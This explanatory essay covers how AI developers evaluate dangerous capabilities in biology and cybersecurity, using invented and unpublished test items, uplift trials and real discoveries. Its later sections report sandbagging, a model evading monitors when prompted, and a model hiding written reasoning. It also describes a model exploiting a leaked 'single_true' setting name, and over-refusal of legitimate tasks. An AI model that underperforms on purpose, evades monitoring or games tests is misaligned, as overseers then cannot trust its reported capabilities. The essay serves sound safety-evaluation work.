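A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help to someone trying to cause great harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

Invented stimuli are much more informative about a model's ability to help with new threats than with known ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both assess the two separately. Under the rules in OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human intervention. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar distinction.

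### When remembering is enough

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about a published laboratory method, but only 40% of matched questions about an invented one. In a test of reasoning, this gap would suggest that the higher score overstates the model's skill. But a familiarity gap does not show that a model is safe, because someone who wants to misuse the published method still gets the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

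The score on the invented method helps show whether the model's ability will extend to cases nobody has written down, including new threats and known methods that fail in undocumented ways. A low score is therefore some reassurance about unfamiliar problems but none about well-documented ones.

Contamination can still inflate a hazard score, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns. A model that has seen a benchmark's answer key may answer correctly but know little else about the subject, while one that learned the same answers from scientific papers probably knows much more. New questions about real hazards can tell these cases apart, because the leaked key doesn't help with them but knowledge of the subject does. Most of that knowledge wouldn't help with questions about an invented organism, so such questions are a poor test of how much a model could help someone with known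 threats.

### Unpublished questions in biology

Two of OpenAI's tests allow a rough comparison of published and unpublished material. ProtocolQA uses well-known laboratory procedures with a serious error added to each. The model is given the failed result and must explain how to fix the procedure. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online. Anyone who started from a published procedure had to change several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and its result.

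| | ProtocolQA (published) | TroubleshootingBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 108 | 156 |
| 80th percentile of experts | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct | 45.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored below the strong experts on published procedures and above them on unpublished ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on memorised procedures. However, the two sets have different authors and different kinds of error, and different experts took each test. The result therefore supports the claim that the model can troubleshoot procedures it has not read more than it supports the claim that unfamiliarity makes no difference.

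SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found a similar sign that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 could do more than recall information. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study researchers had carried out but not yet published. The model could not have recalled the unpublished study, but some of the experiments may have been obvious next steps.

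To assess the risk of new threats, both developers use unpublished measurements of harmless biological material. In one of Anthropic's tests, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an experiment but is not told what the scores measure, so it can recall little that would help. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Claude Opus 5's average results beat those of at least three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

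Anthropic calls this test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", and another experiment suggests why it is insufficient. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on the automated biology tests, but an early version of Opus 5 did worse when Anthropic had each model plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget and a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while the early Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after abandoning part of the goal, and none in another. Three runs are very few, but Anthropic used them as part of its case that Opus 5 is the less capable model for novel threats.

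Testers using a new dataset must also decide what score would be dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and asked it to predict the rest, keeping well-studied variants out of the test half. The model's predictions explained 40% of the variation, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 60%. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so it is an informed judgement about risk that no experiment has confirmed.

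Epoch AI reviewed eight AI developers' biological-risk tests and found that models quickly reach very high scores on publicly described benchmarks, while the methods and results of most other tests are often opaque. Secret tests can also become outdated if developers keep reusing them. In its review of the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with outside groups to develop new tests for novel threats and to run more tests with people.

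### New software flaws and an imaginary company

ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test, gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100%. Because models may have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new one.

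Several things besides unfamiliarity could have caused these large drops. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow a complete attack, so a perfect score may be impossible. It also attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% score to a turn limit, since the model scored 11.5% under looser limits.

The two versions may not count success in the same way either. OpenAI describes the new one as a test of whether a model can run any code it chooses on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the original without once achieving this, so the original appears to give partial credit. The 61-point drop for GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of how much it relied on memory. Its 39% score on recent flaws is still good evidence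 of skill, as is its discovery and use of two flaws nobody had known about.

Differences between public and private tests can mislead in the same way. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, than on the tests its developer had chosen to report. In software engineering, DeepSeek scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on a public benchmark and 16 points below on an unpublished one. Contamination could explain the wider gap, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern, trailing Opus 4.6 by 6 points on the public benchmark and 19 on the unpublished one. The unpublished benchmark may instead separate strong models from weaker ones better.

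UK AISI and CAISI also use an entirely invented target, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 computers, and an attack on it has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. One of them completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and another in seven.

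UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They don't extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the invented network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included an attack route, which a real network may not have.

### What a harmless stand-in leaves out

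A tester could do something similar in biology by inventing an organism, stating its properties and asking a model to solve a problem with the same structure as a dangerous real-world problem. Researchers could publish such a test with less risk because its answers would not apply directly to anything real.

An invented problem that matches a dangerous real one step by step may be easy to translate back, which would make it nearly as hazardous as the original. A looser match is safer to publish but provides less evidence about whether a model could do the real task. An invented organism also behaves exactly as described, whereas much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in details that no description includes. For example, cells can die for no obvious reason, and a worker has to notice that something looks wrong.

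Some fictional biology tests instead measure whether a model recognises danger. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 46 fictional scenarios that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard, and on 61 legitimate tasks. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the fictional scenarios and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks.

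LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates, which suggests that models were mostly reacting to technical vocabulary. If so, invented names could make a model more willing to attempt a problem, and a test that uses them might reveal an ability that refusals had hidden. Word choice can also cause a refusal. The word "attack" probably made Gemini 1.5 Pro refuse a harmless puzzle about blocks.

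### Do scores on stand-ins predict real success?

Researchers can't ethically check a safe stand-in task by having people carry out the real attack. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an indirect check. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions and calculate how similar they are. They would use a stand-in to draw conclusions about a dangerous task only if it had first predicted performance on other safe tasks within a chosen range of similarity.

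Vaccaro and colleagues' example of a passing standard is an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction, which leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Extending the prediction from safe tasks to the dangerous one would still require assuming that the measure of similarity captures what matters. They propose this approach but do not report a test of it.

They also want evaluations to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do:

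U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A U of 1 means the model makes no difference. On written and computer-based tasks, the benefit can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, and those who also had language models answered over 17%, so U is about 3.4. The study's own figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, which would make it somewhat larger. On one long-form virology test, however, the models made no clear difference.

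The best evidence about physical work is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks together safely modelled the work needed to produce a virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from mid-2025, which did well on biology benchmarks. Participants received no instructions beyond safety and chatbot training and had to choose their own materials.

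Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). U is therefore 0.79, but with so few successes the true value could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models got further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks gave an estimated benefit of about 1.4 times, but the range again includes no benefit. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

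The trial shows that a model can score highly on a benchmark without helping novices much in the laboratory. This result may not hold for current models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025. In contrast, UK AISI found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for a difficult virus procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Both findings could be right, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out.

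### Real discoveries

When a model discovers something new, testers have direct evidence that it can handle novelty and don't need invented material as a stand-in. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find the attack, which is much better than those already known.

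The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but had not established whether HAWK's structure had one that could be found efficiently. The model could therefore have read why such a symmetry would matter, but it would have had to find the symmetry itself. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

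This is stronger evidence of original ability than a high score on an invented puzzle, because the problem was real and experts had tried to solve it. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed, because Anthropic chose which problems to attempt and which results to present, and does not give a success rate over all its attempts. The researcher also gave occasional guidance, but it was mostly about project management, and the researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

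*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) has 191 tasks, including schemes that researchers already know how to break and schemes with no known practical attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the first group, where recall could help, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the second. The schemes in the second group are probably harder as well as less familiar, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone. But if no practical attack on a scheme has been published, a model that breaks it can't be recalling a published solution.

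Discoveries can also take a long time to check. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so researchers could confirm that it works. In the same project, the model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack is far too demanding to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that the model had developed in a week. A test of invented problems with known answers can't show that a model will advance a field, but it is much quicker to mark.

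### Reasoning that leaves no record

Developers try to detect misuse and misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. This works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. *Think Fast* (June 2026) uses tests including LingOly-TOO, the set of respelled olympiad puzzles, to estimate how long a task models can do without visible reasoning.

Such estimates usually take the form of a time horizon. If a model's 50% time horizon is ten minutes, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes. If a model solves a respelled puzzle without showing any steps, that is better evidence that it worked something out internally than a quick answer to a familiar question, which it may only have memorized.

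OpenAI tracks a similar time horizon for competition mathematics. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra has more control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require, so hazardous work on unfamiliar problems may remain easier to monitor than the recall of known hazards. QwQ-32B wrote much longer chains of thought for disguised planning problems, which fits this idea, but it is only one small model.

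### Scores that are too high

A hazard score can be too high because a grader mistakes a fluent confabulation for expertise. The risk is greatest in open-ended conversations about topics so specialised that few people can check the details. For example, GPT-5.5 misread a scientific paper and kept defending its false conclusion until SecureBio's experts pointed out the mistake. A grader who hadn't read the paper might have given the model credit.

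Nobody seems to know how often graders make this mistake. Testers could measure it by adding invented techniques and materials to some of the questions, as Jung and Gonen did with imaginary concepts. If graders reward a confident explanation of a technique that does not exist, their marks are unreliable.

Some tests can also be passed without biological skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that simple statistics, such as sequence length, can solve some tests based on genetic sequences. Using unpublished sequences doesn't prevent this, because the same shortcut may work on them. Running a simple program that uses only such statistics on the same test helps show how much of a model's score requires an understanding of biology.

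A careless detail in a test can also give away an answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test.

### Scores that are too low

Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a capable model can fail for many reasons, including refusal. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 unpublished questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge (63%), below the expert level of 48 (80%). It refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to another 16, and counting those as correct raises its score to 90%. It would have reached the expert level by answering 10 of those 16 correctly. To avoid this problem, OpenAI and Anthropic run some tests on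 versions of their models without the usual training to refuse.

A test can also miss a capability if the tester stops prompting too soon. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, Claude replied that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher responded that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude then reorganised its search and, after a few more messages of encouragement, found a new attack.

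*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) shows how much a model's results can depend on the user. The experiment took place shortly before the publication of a long report on a new biological threat, so the models could not have been trained on the report's findings. Ten biologists who didn't know about the threat spent an hour using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to predict its consequences. Their answers averaged 28.5 out of 100, while an old magazine article scored 36. When Esvelt, who had helped write the report, questioned the same model while trying not to give anything away, its summary scored 80.2. A smaller model questioned the same way scored only 5.

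The biologists had mostly accepted a confident but wrong claim that the model made early, while Esvelt kept asking it for examples and asking it to reconsider. The higher score may overstate what the model could do by itself, because someone who knows the answer can steer a conversation without meaning to. Esvelt acknowledges this, and the study covers only one threat and a few people. Still, testing only with uninformed users would not have shown that the model could reason about the threat at all.

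A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and evade its monitors, the model could remain undetected. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model sandbags unprompted. Evaluation awareness would make the problem worse, because a model that recognises hazard tests could underperform only on them. A low score after unlearning could also be the result of sandbagging.

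A simple calculation shows how these possibilities weaken a failed test. Suppose that before the test there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would fail with probability f, then after a failure the chance that it has the ability is

f / (1 + f)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a model without it would always fail a given test. If a model with the capability would fail 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%. If poor prompting, refusals or sandbagging raise that failure rate to 50%, the chance falls only to about 33%. Success on a new item is much more informative, because there are few ways to solve an unseen problem without some relevant skill.

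A harmless invented problem with the same structure as a dangerous one can help explain why a model fails the dangerous one. If the model solves the invented problem, it evidently has the general reasoning skill, so it may be refusing, holding back, or missing some specialised fact on the dangerous one. Testing a version of the model without refusal training can help rule out refusal, and supplying the specialised facts in a secure setting can test whether the model lacked them.
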